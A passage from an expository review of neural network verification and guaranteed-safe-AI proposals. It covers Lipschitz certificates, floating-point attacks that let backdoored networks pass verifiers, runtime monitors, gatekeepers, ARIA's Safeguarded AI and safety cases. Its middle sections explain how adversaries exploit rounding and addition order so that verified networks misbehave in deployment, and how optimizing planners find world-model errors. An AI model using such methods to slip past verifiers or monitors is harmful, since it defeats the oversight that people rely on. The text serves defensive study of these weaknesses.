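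An *incomplete* verifier may stop without an answer, as the first calculation did. A *complete* verifier runs until it finds a proof or a counterexample, which can take very long for a large network. Researchers have written more than a dozen verifiers and compare them in a yearly competition. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), describes the competition's aim as an objective comparison of scalability and speed.

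Verifiers can also prove properties other than robustness. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a network that advises aircraft on avoiding collisions. The network picks one of five pieces of advice based on five measurements, such as the distance to another aircraft. Its designers wanted a proof that it never advises "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is straight ahead and approaching.

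### One constant for the whole network

A cheaper kind of certificate relies on a *Lipschitz constant*, a limit $L$ on how fast the margin can change as the input moves. If the input moves by at most $\epsilon$, the margin can fall by at most $L\epsilon$. The label is therefore safe when, for every rival label,

$$\text{margin} \;>\; L \cdot \epsilon.$$

To find $L$, the certifier multiplies together the largest factors by which each layer can stretch the distance between two inputs. In the small network above, the first layer's weights are 2 and 1, so its factor is $\sqrt{2^2 + 1^2} \approx 2.24$. The last layer's weights are 1 and −1, so its factor is $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$. Replacing negative numbers with zero never moves two values further apart, so its factor is 1, and $L$ is about 3.16.

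At $x = 0.5$ the margin is 1, so the check certifies any radius below $1/3.16$, or about 0.32. This is very cautious, because the margin of this network never changes faster than $x$ does, and no input would change the label. But the certifier calculates $L$ only once per network (once per pair of labels if there are more than two), and each certificate then takes only a few multiplications and comparisons.

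### Early false certificates

Rounding errors can occur both when the network runs and when the verifier does its own calculations. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, attacked MIPVerify, a complete verifier that uses commercial optimisation software. They dimmed ordinary images until MIPVerify only just certified each one. Then they found the image in the certified region that came closest to changing the label, and made tiny random changes to it until rounding errors changed the label. PyTorch can calculate the same layer in several ways, on a processor or a graphics card, and each rounds differently, so they had to search for separate images for each.

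In *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues (2021) built networks whose actual behaviour was completely different from their verified behaviour. The attack relied on the network and the verifier adding numbers in different orders. They also used it to hide a backdoor in a network, which passed verification just as the original did but misbehaved when a certain pattern appeared in the image. Very small random changes to the weights defeat this attack, but Zombori and colleagues expect that others are possible. They argue that a verifier should analyse the network as computers run it, including the order of additions.

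Jin and colleagues, whose smoothing result Voráček and Hein could not reproduce, also attacked verifiers. Unlike Jia and Rinard, they started from unaltered test images. For each one, they found a nearby image that the network labeled differently, measured the distance between the two, and tested whether the verifier would certify the original image as robust at that distance. On an ordinary network for classifying handwritten digits, the verifier wrongly certified 1,531 of 9,671 images (15.8%).

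That figure probably exaggerates the problem. Each test used the largest radius at which the guarantee could hold, whereas a user normally picks a round number in advance. Jin and colleagues also measured the distances in ordinary floating point, so an image slightly outside the radius could be measured as inside it. They repeated the attack on linear classifiers, which are much simpler than neural networks, using a guaranteed upper limit on the distance. The best success rate on handwritten digits fell from 23.24% to 0.16%. They did not repeat it on neural networks.

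Subtracting a fixed safety allowance from every radius is not enough, because the rounding error grows with the number of operations and the size of the numbers. In one contrived linear classifier, the error reached about 1,000. The proposed repair is *interval arithmetic*, in which the certifier replaces each number with a range that is sure to contain the exact value, and reports the lower end of the final range. With this repair, the attack on random linear classifiers never succeeded. But the repair accounts only for rounding in the certifier, and the network still rounds when it runs.

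### Which network is the proof about?

A verifier is sound for the real-number network if its bounds always contain the output that exact arithmetic would give, and sound for the deployed network if they always contain what the running program returns. A verifier can be sound for the real-number network but not for the deployed one, even if it accounts for all of its own rounding errors.

Take the sum

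$$2^{24} + 1 - 2^{24}.$$

The exact answer is 1, and a computer using doubles gets 1. Many networks run in *single precision*, a 32-bit format that keeps 24 significant binary digits. In this format, $2^{24} + 1$ lies halfway between two representable numbers and rounds back to $2^{24}$, so the final answer is 0. If the computer subtracts first and then adds 1, it gets 1 in single precision too.

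If a verifier calculates this sum in doubles with interval arithmetic, it gets a range that contains only 1. That range is correct for real numbers but excludes the 0 that the deployed program returns. A single-precision verifier would have the same problem if it subtracted first. If it added first, it would round $2^{24} + 1$ both down and up and get a range from 0 to 2, which covers every case but is much wider.

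People who design a network can exploit this. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* describes backdoors triggered by the computing environment rather than the input. Such a network contains a calculation whose result depends on the precision or the order of additions, so the network behaves well under the arithmetic the verifier assumes but differently under the arithmetic used in deployment. In 2025 the researchers who built these networks tested them on several well-known verifiers. Every verifier missed at least the networks that reacted to precision and those that used the hardest test of operation order.

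A better verifier of the same kind wouldn't help much, because these verifiers were already doing what their proofs require. To be sound for deployment, a verifier must account for the number format and for either the actual order of every sum or all the orders the hardware might use. Allowing for more possibilities widens the bounds, so the verifier can certify fewer inputs.

Besides rounding, translation between file formats can make the two networks differ. Cordeiro and colleagues note that a verifier normally receives the trained network translated into a format called ONNX, which does not formally define what its operations mean. Its documentation describes convolution, a basic operation in image networks, in one sentence, and refers readers to libraries such as NumPy and PyTorch for details of some other operations. The language in which users write the property they want to verify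 has no formal definition either, and a robustness claim that takes one line of mathematics takes a couple of thousand lines in it. A working group has started on a stricter version of ONNX for safety-related systems. Until something like it exists, nobody can prove that the translated network matches the original, so this part of the guarantee depends on testing.

### A certifier with a machine-checked proof

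The Lipschitz check is simple enough that a research team could write a certifier and prove the code correct. Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, did this in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof checker. Their certifier builds on an earlier, unverified one by Leino and colleagues, in which they found three faults:

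- To avoid dividing by zero, the code added a tiny constant to a length before dividing by it. For layers with very small weights, this made the estimated stretch too small, and so $L$ as well.
- When several labels tied for the highest score, the code ignored the tied rivals. If every label tied, it certified the answer at any radius, although the slightest change could alter it.
- Rounding could turn the constant for a network with extremely small weights into zero, which also led to certificates at any radius.

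To exploit the first fault, Tobler and colleagues took a digit classifier with no special robustness and rescaled two of its layers so that the changes cancelled out. The old certifier then reported that 98.42% of 10,000 test images were correctly labelled and robust at a radius of 1.58. For 8,682 of the images it had certified, they found another image within that radius that the classifier labelled differently.

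There was also a mistake in the method. The old certifier estimated how far a layer can stretch distances by applying the layer to a random vector again and again. This approaches the true figure from below, so stopping early gives an $L$ that is too small, while a certificate needs one that is at least large enough. Tobler and colleagues used *Gram iteration* instead, which approaches it from above. It starts from the matrix of weights $M_0$ and repeatedly computes

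$$M_{i+1} = M_i^{\mathsf T} M_i.$$

Each step squares the matrix's largest stretch. After $n$ steps, the certifier takes the square root of the sum of the squared entries of $M_n$, which is never smaller than the largest stretch of $M_n$. It then takes the square root $n$ more times to undo the squaring. The result is an upper limit on the original matrix's largest stretch, and with enough steps it is very close to the true value.

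Their certifier uses exact fractions, so it has no rounding errors that its proof does not cover. It certified 95.74% of 10,000 handwritten digits at a radius of 0.3, compared with 95.76% for the old one. This took 17 minutes of preparation and then about 8 milliseconds per image. For a network that classifies the small colour photographs in CIFAR-10, the preparation took 19 hours.

The proof eliminated all three faults, which is good evidence for verifying code of this kind. But it defines the neural network using real numbers, as Tobler and colleagues openly state. The certifier's exact arithmetic does not remove the rounding errors in the network it certifies.

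### Testing the verified certifier

The Lipschitz check usually overestimates how much the margin can fall, perhaps by more than rounding could ever add, so this gap could be harmless. Murray, one of the certifier's developers, tested this in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026), using the three networks from the earlier work in single precision.

The first search could use any input that the format can represent. For each network, it found 30 pairs of inputs that the network labelled differently, although the certifier had certified one of them at a radius that included the other. Murray confirmed every pair in exact arithmetic. The radii ranged from about $4 \times 10^{-8}$ to $2 \times 10^{-6}$. These are smaller than any possible change to a digital image, since changing one pixel by one brightness level is a distance of about 0.004. Still,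 the certificates were false, so the check is unsound for the running network despite the caution built into it.

The second search was closer to what a user would care about. It started from the test images certified at the standard radii, between 0.141 and 0.3, and looked within the radius of each for another valid digital image with a different label. It found none for the three networks as originally trained.

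In the third experiment, Murray played an adversary who sets the weights. The altered networks produce very large intermediate values that cancel out in exact arithmetic. On a real machine the values cancel but their rounding errors remain, about a million times larger than before in the digit network. The certifier noticed nothing, because the real-number network was almost the same. The search now refuted ordinary certificates at the standard radii:

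| Network | Standard radius | Refuted certificates | Share of all certificates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 0.3 | 24 | 0.25% |
| Clothing (Fashion MNIST) | 0.25 | 204 | 2.5% |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 0.141 | 370 | 7.9% |

These are minimum figures, because the search can miss counterexamples. The altered digit network classified 98.33% of test images correctly, compared with 98.40% before, so a buyer who checked only its accuracy would not suspect the alteration.

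The third experiment does not strictly contradict the machine-checked theorem, because the alteration adds constants to some layers' sums and the theorem covers only networks without such constants. Extending the certifier to these constants is straightforward in real arithmetic, since they do not affect $L$. The tiny-radius counterexamples need no such extension and show directly that the theorem's conclusion is false for the running network.

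### Paying for rounding separately

A larger $L$ cannot solve this. However close two inputs are, rounding can move their outputs apart by some fixed amount, so no constant multiplied by the distance will cover it. Murray's repair keeps $L$ for the real-number network and adds a separate limit on how far rounding can move the margin. The certifier now requires

$$\hat m(x) - L\epsilon - E_{\text{centre}} - E_{\text{ball}} > 0,$$

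where $\hat m(x)$ is the margin that the running network reports for the original input. The true margin there may be lower by up to $E_{\text{centre}}$. Moving to another input within the radius can reduce the true margin by a further $L\epsilon$. At that input, the running network's margin may be lower than the true one by up to $E_{\text{ball}}$. Suppose the reported margin is 2 and $L\epsilon$ is 1.5. The old check would certify the label. The new one also does so if each rounding limit is 0.1, but refuses if each is 0.3.

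To calculate the rounding limits, the certifier goes through the network one layer at a time. If $D_{k-1}$ limits the error coming into layer $k$, the error leaving it is at most

$$D_k = \alpha_k D_{k-1} + \beta_k,$$

where $\alpha_k$ is the most that the layer can magnify an existing error and $\beta_k$ is the new rounding error that it can add. The input itself has no error, so $D_0$ is zero. At each layer the certifier also checks that no number can grow too large for the format, because the usual limits on rounding error would then fail.

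The error bound for a sum holds in whatever order the numbers are added, which removes one of the weaknesses the planted backdoors exploited. The user still has to tell the certifier which number format the network will run in.

The repaired certifier rejected every counterexample from the three experiments, and it certified nothing at all at the standard radii for the altered networks. A user would therefore see that something was wrong. For honest networks, the price is a smaller share of inputs that are both correctly labelled and certified:

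| Network | Real-number check | With rounding limits | With extra measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 95.40% | 95.17% | 95.31% |
| Fashion MNIST | 79.54% | 78.47% | 79.08% |
| CIFAR-10 | 35.95% | 16.96% | 27.52% |
| HIGGS (particle collisions) | 62.69% | 59.13% | 61.97% |
| EMNIST, 62 types of character | 75.37% | 74.54% | 75.01% |
| EMNIST, 47 types of character | 71.25% | 68.33% | 70.06% |

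The last column is for developers who can examine a network before they release it. They run a double-precision copy alongside the single-precision one and measure how much the two differ, which gives tighter limits than assuming the worst case at every layer.

CIFAR-10 loses far more than the others. Rounding errors grow with the size of the numbers in the input, while the allowed change $L\epsilon$ shrinks with the radius. A CIFAR-10 image is about 207 times as large as its radius by this measure, compared with 35 times for the images of 62 types of character. The network for those characters has the same hidden layers as the CIFAR-10 network but loses less than one percentage point, so network size does not explain the difference.

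The second search found no false certificates for the original digit network, but it could have missed some. With the extra measurements, the repaired certifier proves that 95.65% of the 10,000 digit test images are robust on the running network. The real-number check had certified 95.74%, so only nine of its certificates remain in doubt. For CIFAR-10, more than a quarter of the real-number certificates remain in doubt.

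An older tool, ERAN, also accounts for rounding, but it attaches an allowance to each product in its analysis, and these build up quickly. On CIFAR-10 its share of correct and certified images fell from 41.26% to 3.00% when it had to allow for single precision, even though Murray's test charged it for less rounding than it should have. (ERAN measures distance differently and was certifying a smaller region, so its figures are not directly comparable with those in the table.)

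### What the repaired guarantee still trusts

Murray checked the theory in Rocq, a proof assistant like Lean. The proofs assume ten standard facts about matrices and some of Rocq's usual axioms. A separate Python program of about 2,000 lines issues the certificates, and nobody has proved that it follows the theory. Its real-number part gives exactly the same results as the verified certifier on the three original networks. For the new part, which handles rounding in the network, Murray relied on careful auditing and the rejected counterexamples.

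The 2025 certifier is verified code, but its definition of the network leaves out rounding. Rounding is included in the 2026 certifier's proof, though the code itself is unverified, and Murray names a verified version as future work.

Murray used AI systems to help develop the ideas, write the Rocq proofs and write the Python program. This matters little for the proofs, because Rocq checked them and Murray audited the definitions and theorem statements by hand. The Python code has no such protection, so a mistake like the one in Leino and colleagues' handling of tied scores could go undetected.

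The theory also assumes that the machine follows the standard rules for floating point. TensorFlow, a popular machine-learning library, breaks these rules in single precision by replacing subnormal numbers, the very small ones that slowed down Fuzz, with zero. Murray worked out how to adjust the limits for this but did not check the adjustment in Rocq, and ran the experiments in simpler code that follows the standard. Graphics cards often merge several operations into one or use special routines for speed, which the theory does not yet cover. A certificate for single precision on a standard processor therefore gives little assurance about the same network on a specialised chip until someone extends the theory to that chip.

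### Accident or adversary?

For ordinary networks in single precision, rounding alone seems unlikely to produce a false certificate at a useful radius. Murray's search found none, and the repaired certifier confirms nearly all of the digit certificates. Jin and colleagues did find failures on an ordinary network, but with radii chosen at the very edge. Still, Jia and Rinard mention that two well-known verifiers had occasionally given wrong results on large benchmarks without being attacked.

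The risk of accidents grows as precision falls. In a 16-bit format, Murray's counterexamples had radii of up to about 0.009, which is more than two brightness levels in one pixel. That is still far below the standard radii, but the repaired certifier could not certify any images in this format because its bounds on rounding error become too loose to be useful. ERAN's bounds do too. We therefore know much less about 16-bit networks, although large models commonly run in 16 bits or fewer.

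An adversary has a much easier job, because anyone who supplies a network controls its weights and often has some say in how it runs. Jia and Rinard describe a buyer who uses a verifier to decide whether to accept an untrusted network, and Zombori and colleagues worry about official certification schemes that might rely on such tools. In both cases, a supplier who wants an unsafe network to pass may have the access these attacks need. The attacks require more access than Mironov's attack on private databases, which only involved asking questions and reading the answers, but a certificate meant to check on a supplier has to hold up against that supplier.

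A developer who trains a network honestly and certifies it at a radius well above the rounding error can reasonably rely on a proof that assumes exact real-number arithmetic, provided the certifier has no bugs. A buyer of someone else's network needs a proof that covers the arithmetic used in deployment, or at least a certifier that issues no certificate when rounding could change the result.

Proofs of that kind exist only for small networks. The networks in Murray's experiments have between about 216,000 and 4.2 million weights. Tools that translate a network into C and verify the resulting program can model the program's arithmetic more directly, but Murray reports that the largest network in their benchmark has 170,000 weights and that the tools solve few of the benchmark problems. Researchers have applied Lipschitz certificates to image classifiers with billions of weights, but these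 certificates assume real-number arithmetic.

Leading language models often have hundreds of billions of weights, and their structure is also harder to handle. Murray's theory requires the steps between layers to be free of rounding. Replacing negative numbers with zero meets this requirement, but the smooth functions in most language models don't. These models also rescale values between layers and add earlier results to later ones, and the theory would need an extra error term for each of these steps. Murray expects such terms could be added, but with 16-bit arithmetic the existing limits are already too loose to certify even a small digit classifier.

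## What do proposals for guaranteed safe AI assume?

Neural network verifiers prove statements about inputs and outputs, such as "no small change to this picture alters its label". Guaranteed safe AI aims to prove statements about what happens afterwards, such as "this controller will never flood the building". Proving this requires a mathematical description of the building as well as the controller.

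### World model, specification and verifier

David Dalrymple, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and 14 other researchers proposed the framework in 2024. It has three components. A *world model* describes how the AI system's outputs affect its surroundings. A *safety specification* defines which effects are acceptable. A *verifier* produces an auditable certificate that the system meets the specification relative to the world model.

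Suppose an AI system controls the valve that fills a 100-litre water tank, and the specification requires that the tank never overflow. According to the world model, at most 3 litres per second flow in while the valve is open, the valve closes within 2 seconds of a command, and the level sensor is accurate. The verifier proves that the controller always orders the valve to close by the time the sensor reads 90 litres. The water can then rise to at most

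$$90 + 3 \times 2 = 96 \text{ litres}.$$

A specification can also forbid an AI system from communicating outside certain channels, copying itself to other computers or changing its own code. People can write the specification by hand, or an AI system can write or learn it. The world model doesn't have to cover everything, and it can differ from any model the AI system uses for planning. Much of the framework's appeal is that a valid certificate would rule out the specified harms even from a system with hidden harmful goals, without anyone having to find those goals inside the network.

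The framework ranks the options for each component by how much safety they would provide. A very weak world model might contain only the assumption that new data will resemble the training data. Stronger ones describe causes and effects with probabilities, and the most ambitious would be simplified models proved faithful to the laws of physics. Specifications range from rules about outputs alone to rules about outcomes, such as a limit on how much the system may increase the probability of a harm compared with doing nothing.

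The strongest result a verifier can produce is a proof that the system always meets the specification. The next best is a proven upper limit on the probability that it doesn't. Some verifiers might prove only that the system approaches safety as it receives more data or computing power. All three count as quantitative guarantees in the framework, although the third is of little use to someone deploying a system today unless the proof also shows how fast the system approaches safety. Passing a set of tests provides none of these guarantees.

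Differential privacy needs hardly any world model, only a model of what the attacker can observe. Designers got even that wrong when they left out running time. A guarantee about physical or social effects requires modeling far more, and critics doubt that anyone can write a specification that is both achievable and sufficient.

The framework's supporters acknowledge this dependence. Dalrymple, Bengio, Russell and Max Tegmark all contributed to the *Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a statement of research priorities in AI safety. It describes formal verification as giving a 100% guarantee "given specified assumptions", and adds that current methods cannot provide strong assurance about the behaviour of the most advanced models.

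### When the world model is wrong

If the valve takes 4 seconds to close, the water can reach 102 litres and overflow the tank. The proof is still correct, but the world model no longer describes the tank accurately.

One remedy is to make the world model pessimistic. A *sound over-approximation* includes everything the real system can do, and usually some things it can't. If the engineers believe that the valve closes within 2 seconds, they can have the model allow up to 3. The highest possible level is then 99 litres, and the proof still holds. Interval arithmetic does the same for rounded numbers.

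More pessimistic assumptions make the controller less useful. If the model allows 5 seconds, the controller has to close the valve by 85 litres, so part of the tank stays empty. If the model is pessimistic enough about enough things, the only provably safe controller is one that never opens the valve.

A proof also cannot establish that the model includes everything the tank can do. An engineer might derive the closing time from the spring's strength and the laws of mechanics, which would be better than guessing. But the derivation assumes that this particular spring matches its data sheet and that nobody has connected a second pipe. As with proofs about programs, more work replaces an assumption with a lower-level and probably safer one, but does not remove the need for assumptions.

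Runtime monitoring is a second remedy. A monitor compares sensor readings with what the model permits. If the valve takes 2.1 seconds when the model allows 2, the monitor puts the system into a safe mode, where people can switch it off. *Safeguarded AI* (Ammann, 2026), the current plan of a British government research programme, describes a main controller, a monitor and a backup controller, with a certificate that covers all three together.

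Switching to a backup controller works when a sensor can measure the first sign of trouble before the harm occurs. A monitor could detect a valve slowing over several months, but it would have no warning of a valve that jams open the first time it fails. The backup controller's certificate also relies on a model, and the monitor switches to the backup exactly when observations have contradicted the model. It would therefore be wise to prove the backup safe under much weaker assumptions, for example by giving it a separate valve.

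Monitoring would have done little to protect the private databases. The answers that Mironov used to steal records from PINQ looked like ordinary noisy counts, so a monitor that checked whether answers were plausible would not have detected the attack. A hospital also can't take back a number once it has published it. Failures in physical systems are often easier to stop, because an operator may be able to close a valve before the water overflows.

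### A small chance of error at every step

The third remedy is to deploy the system for a short time and then look again. The 2024 framework supports this with a simple bound. Suppose that at each step, given that the model has been right so far, the probability that it is wrong is at most $p$. The chance that it survives the first step is at least $1-p$, the chance that it survives two is at least $(1-p)^2$, and so on. After $n$ steps,

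$$\Pr[\text{the guarantee still holds}] \;\ge\; (1-p)^n \;\approx\; e^{-np}.$$

For a million steps, this gives about 0.37 if $p$ is one in a million and about 0.999 if $p$ is one in a billion. These are lower limits because a model can be wrong about something harmless.

A controller that makes one decision per second reaches a million steps in under 12 days. Over a year it makes about 32 million decisions, so even a $p$ of one in a billion lowers the bound to 0.97. If a company runs a thousand such controllers, the bound on all of them staying within their models for the year is practically zero.

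With $p$ at one in a million, the bound is 0.99 for a deployment of 10,000 steps but 0.37 for a hundred such deployments in a row, because together they make a million steps. Short deployments reduce the total risk only if people learn something between them, for instance by measuring the valve again and correcting the model.

The bound is correct, but it needs a value for $p$, which the proof doesn't supply. The obvious way to get one is from experience. If a model has been right for $m$ independent steps, we can say with 95% confidence that $p$ is at most about $3/m$. To support a claim of one in a billion, the model would have to be right 3 billion times in a row, which takes about 95 years at one step per second. If the specification allows one catastrophe per thousand years, $p$ must be around $3 \times 10^{-11}$ at the same pace, and confirming that by observation would take about 3,000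 years. Testers can run many copies at once or use a simulator, but a simulator is another world model. Gilbert and McMillan faced a similar calculation when they asked how many runs it takes to verify a tiny delta.

### When the system chooses its own steps

Even 3 billion successes would show only that the model is reliable in situations like the ones people tested. An AI system that searches for the best plan doesn't choose situations at random.

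A planner might compare a trillion plans and pick the one the world model scores highest. If the model is wrong about one plan in a billion, it is wrong about a thousand of them. Some of these errors will make a bad plan look good. If even one makes its plan look better than every plan that really works, the planner will choose that plan, so the model will be wrong about the chosen plan despite being right about almost all the others. Any sufficiently thorough search for high scores will also find the places where the score is wrong, even without malice.

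Some failures in private systems and verified networks followed this pattern. Casacuberta and colleagues' contrived datasets and Murray's altered networks are unlikely to arise by accident, but an adversary can construct them. In both cases, an estimate of $p$ from ordinary use would have been reassuring but useless against an attacker.

The bound can survive an optimizer if $p$ has a stronger meaning. For every possible history $h$ and every action $a$ that the system could take next, the engineers would need to show

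$$\Pr[\text{the model is wrong at the next step} \mid h, a] \;\le\; p.$$

The bound then holds for any strategy, including a hostile one, because no sequence of actions can raise the probability of an error above $p$ at any step. Differential privacy is a worst-case guarantee of the same kind.

We can't get a number of this kind by watching ordinary operation. Suppose the tank's valve has closed on time in a million normal uses. A controller that opens and shuts it ten times a second might wear out the spring within a day, and we can't estimate how likely that is from those million uses. The engineers could forbid rapid switching in the specification, or calculate how the spring wears under the worst permitted commands. Either way, they must already have thought of wear, and they need an argument about springs.

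A valve's manufacturer can probably supply a defensible figure for $p$. But it's hard to see where a worst-case figure of one in a billion would come from for a model of how a city's residents respond to an AI system's messages, and a made-up figure would make the result look much more precise than it is.

### Proofs that reach the hardware

In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) assume that every artificial general intelligence will hack at least as well as the best people do. Proving software safe isn't enough if such a system can attack the machine that runs it, so they want the guarantee to extend from the program down to the physical device.

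The plan combines four mechanisms. *Proof-carrying code* comes with a machine-checkable proof that it meets a specification. *Provably compliant hardware* does not perform any operation that violates its specification. For example, a graphics processor of this kind would run only proof-carrying code. A *provable contract* is a set of rules that secure hardware checks before it allows a physical action, and a *meta-contract* limits how people can change those rules.

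Under the plan, a terrorist group that wanted to use AI to design and release a virus would have to defeat every layer of protection. The design program would produce only provably safe designs, the data centre's processors would not run an uncertified program, and neither the DNA synthesis machine nor the drones meant to spread the virus would start without a proof of safety.

Under these proposals, AI systems may write the code and the proofs, but not the program that checks the proofs. Tegmark and Omohundro mention that one proof language has a checker written in only 300 lines of Python. If the checker is sound, a proof that passes it is valid, whether it came from an untrusted AI system or a mathematician. But no checker can confirm that a world model matches the world.

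Proponents also expect that the most powerful deployed programs won't be neural networks. People would use networks to discover an algorithm and then have AI tools rewrite it as ordinary code, which is easier to verify. This would avoid having to certify a network with hundreds of billions of weights, but perhaps only for some abilities. The *Singapore Consensus* gives the example of a physicist who could write a program to steer a rocket but couldn't write down how to recognise their own mother.

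Tegmark and Omohundro argue that proof is the only dependable path to safe AI. They cite Gödel's completeness theorem, by which every statement that is true in all models of a theory has a proof, and note that computers have finitely many states. They conclude that if a safety property has no proof, there must be some way to violate it, which a powerful enough adversary may find. Conversely, an AI system, however intelligent, "can't do what is provably impossible".

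The claim that something is "provably impossible" holds for the mathematical description of a computer. The physical computer also has a temperature, a power supply and a cache with measurable delays, and the claim covers these only if the description includes them. For example, seL4's proof that secrets do not leak left out the hardware features that Spectre exploited.

Tegmark and Omohundro include the missing link between description and device in their list of open problems. They write that any physical system can be approximated as a computation, so a key challenge is to bound the errors of that approximation and use those bounds to limit how the system can behave. They suggest starting from the hierarchy of approximations that physicists already use. For the valve, this would mean a proof that begins with the mechanics of the spring and ends with a closing time, with an explicit allowance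 for everything the mechanics simplifies.

Some proposals for guaranteed safe AI also call for proofs that a device can detect tampering. A protected device might carry sensors for temperature, acceleration, pressure, and electric and magnetic fields, and erase its cryptographic keys if anything suggests an intrusion. Ideally, a proof would show that the sensors detect every physically possible attack. These proposals note that an attacker could trigger this defence on purpose to disable the device.

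They cite Apple's secure chips and Intel's SGX as existing steps in this direction. Both isolate sensitive computations from the rest of a machine. Similar isolation didn't stop the timing leak that Kirschte and colleagues measured. Nobody seems close to a proof covering every physical attack on a real chip. Even such a proof would cover only the chip's design, so somebody would still have to check that the factory had built the chip to that design.

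### Britain's programme changes course

The largest attempt to put these ideas into practice is probably Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). Dalrymple was its first director. The original plan, from early 2024, was to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical settings under mathematical guarantees. Another aim was to build agreement that powerful AI should act on the world only through a *gatekeeper*, a system that lets an action through only after verifying it.

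ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme had been about to give a team £18 million to develop specialised AI for writing models and proofs. In November 2025, *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* announced that ARIA had cancelled the selection of the team and moved the money to the programme's mathematical tools. Dalrymple said that the last four or five leading models had all exceeded expectations, so most of the abilities the team was meant to develop would probably arrive without the programme's help.

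It later also dropped a planned funding call for physical systems such as power grids because, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, the rapid advance of AI had falsified the hypothesis that developers might not make high-risk AI openly available. A gatekeeper protects people only from systems that must pass through it. Ammann, now the director, adds that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely and that the programme now focuses on making society more resilient.

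The programme's main aim has therefore shifted from proving that a powerful AI system is safe to using AI systems to prove that other things are safe, starting with software. One early idea was a verified firewall for the internet connections of power grids, water systems and air traffic control.

Cybersecurity suits this approach better than most subjects. Tegmark and Omohundro remark that it's quite easy to specify formally that nobody should gain access to a computer without valid credentials, but nobody can do the same for "don't manipulate people". The approach also has a good precedent in HACMS, an American military research programme in which verified components such as seL4 withstood sustained attacks by professional testers on real systems, including a crewed helicopter. The obstacle was the cost of labour, because the work of proving grew quickly with the size of the system. Cheap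 AI labour could change that.

The new plan acknowledges that proofs do not cover everything. As AI systems produce more of the proofs, Ammann writes, "the trust base concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions", and people will have to examine these carefully. The programme is funding tools to help them find edge cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions. Its planned database would store only theorems that have passed a checker, which the plan calls true "modulo the proof checker and its axioms".

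It also raises the hospital's problem with statement (b), that the program carries out the mechanism on paper. A regulator who receives a proof from a company needs good reason to believe that the proof is about the system in question. Ammann suggests borrowing methods from cryptography and software supply chain security, and says that adapting them will take further work.

The programme's latest funding call, which closed in July 2026, had one track for teams that build and verify security-critical components and another for teams that attack those components. Like a privacy audit, these attacks can expose a false assumption that nobody wrote down.

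The plan assumes that AI systems can help do the work without anyone trusting them blindly. How much they can help is an open question, and Ammann says it still depends on how aligned and reliable they are. A proof checker catches an unreliable system's bad proofs, but if that system also helps write the world model and the specification, its mistakes there can pass every check.

### Privacy gaps and their counterparts

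Most of the ways differentially private systems failed have a counterpart in guaranteed safe AI. The table lists these failures alongside what the 2023 proposal and the 2026 plan say about each. "Stated" means that the document names the problem, whether or not anyone has solved it.

| Gap in private systems | Counterpart in guaranteed safe AI | Tegmark and Omohundro | Ammann |
|---|---|---|---|
| Floating-point noise and sums | Rounding in a neural controller or a simulated world | Partly stated: asks for error bounds when a computation stands in for a physical system | Silent |
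| Running time and caches | Effects that the world model leaves out | Partly stated: wants proof that sensors detect every attack on a device | Partly stated: monitors look for observations that contradict the model |
| Mistakes in capping, sensitivity and other surrounding code | Faults in sensors, motors and the software that connects them | Stated: sensors and the integration of systems need guarantees too | Stated: aims to verify whole systems and check code against hardware models |
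| Wrong unit of privacy or neighbouring relation | A specification that omits a harm | Stated: people should keep control of specifications, with AI help | Stated: people should audit them, and affected groups should have a say |
| Shuffled batches analysed as Poisson subsampling | A proof about a different version of the system | Stated: hardware checks the proof that comes with the code | Stated: recipients need evidence that the proof fits the system |
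| Privacy budget spent twice and counted once | Small risks that add up over many steps and systems | Partly stated: wants limits on the probability of bad outcomes, but gives no method for totals | Partly stated: wants rules for combining models, but gives no total across deployments |
| Predictable random seeds | Guessable keys, or random choices that an attacker can predict | Partly stated: mentions secure chips that generate random numbers | Silent |
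| Bugs in proof checkers | The same | Stated: the hardware that checks proofs should itself be provably safe | Stated: theorems hold only if the checker and its axioms are sound |

The proposals are clearest about specifications, which are obviously difficult to write. They say least about the difference between real-number and floating-point arithmetic, which broke all four of the private systems Mironov examined. Ammann's plan describes a neural network as "a continuous function" and presents including one in a model as posing little theoretical difficulty. The network is continuous as a mathematical function, but when it runs in floating point, its values jump from one representable number to the next.

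This matters for the *neural certificate*, one of the plan's more promising ideas. To show that a power grid settles down after a disturbance, it is enough to find a quantity, somewhat like energy, that always decreases until the grid is stable. Finding such a quantity by hand may be hopeless for a complicated grid, so the plan is to train a neural network to compute one and then check it with a small trusted program. If the checker treats both the controller and the certificate as exact functions, rounding could make the quantity rise slightly where it was proved to fall.

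Arithmetic may be the easiest gap in the table to close, since Murray has shown how to add a separate allowance for rounding, at least for small networks in single precision. The gap in the second row is much harder to close because engineers can't look up everything a world model leaves out, the way they can look up how a processor rounds.

### Listing the assumptions in a safety case

Industries such as aviation and nuclear power already use *safety cases*, which are structured arguments that a system's risk is acceptably low. A safety case can combine proofs with weaker evidence. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run on their most advanced models. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" because new and complex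 behaviour appears at each level of capability, which makes a rigorous argument harder than it is for an aircraft.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, describes several layers of defence instead of a single guarantee. Developers contain models in isolated environments during research, test their alignment and monitor them closely during internal use, and guard against misuse after release. A proof could support part of this defence, for instance by showing that the software around an isolated environment blocks every connection on a list.

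For the water tank, the operator might claim that the chance of an overflow in the next 30 days is below 1%, with the controller using the valve at most 100 times a day. The proof that the level stays below 96 litres would be one entry in the safety case. The others might look like this:

- **The valve closes late at most three times in a million uses.** Engineers timed a million closures on identical valves, at the fastest rate that the controller permits, and none was late. Over 3,000 uses, this limits the risk to about 0.9%.
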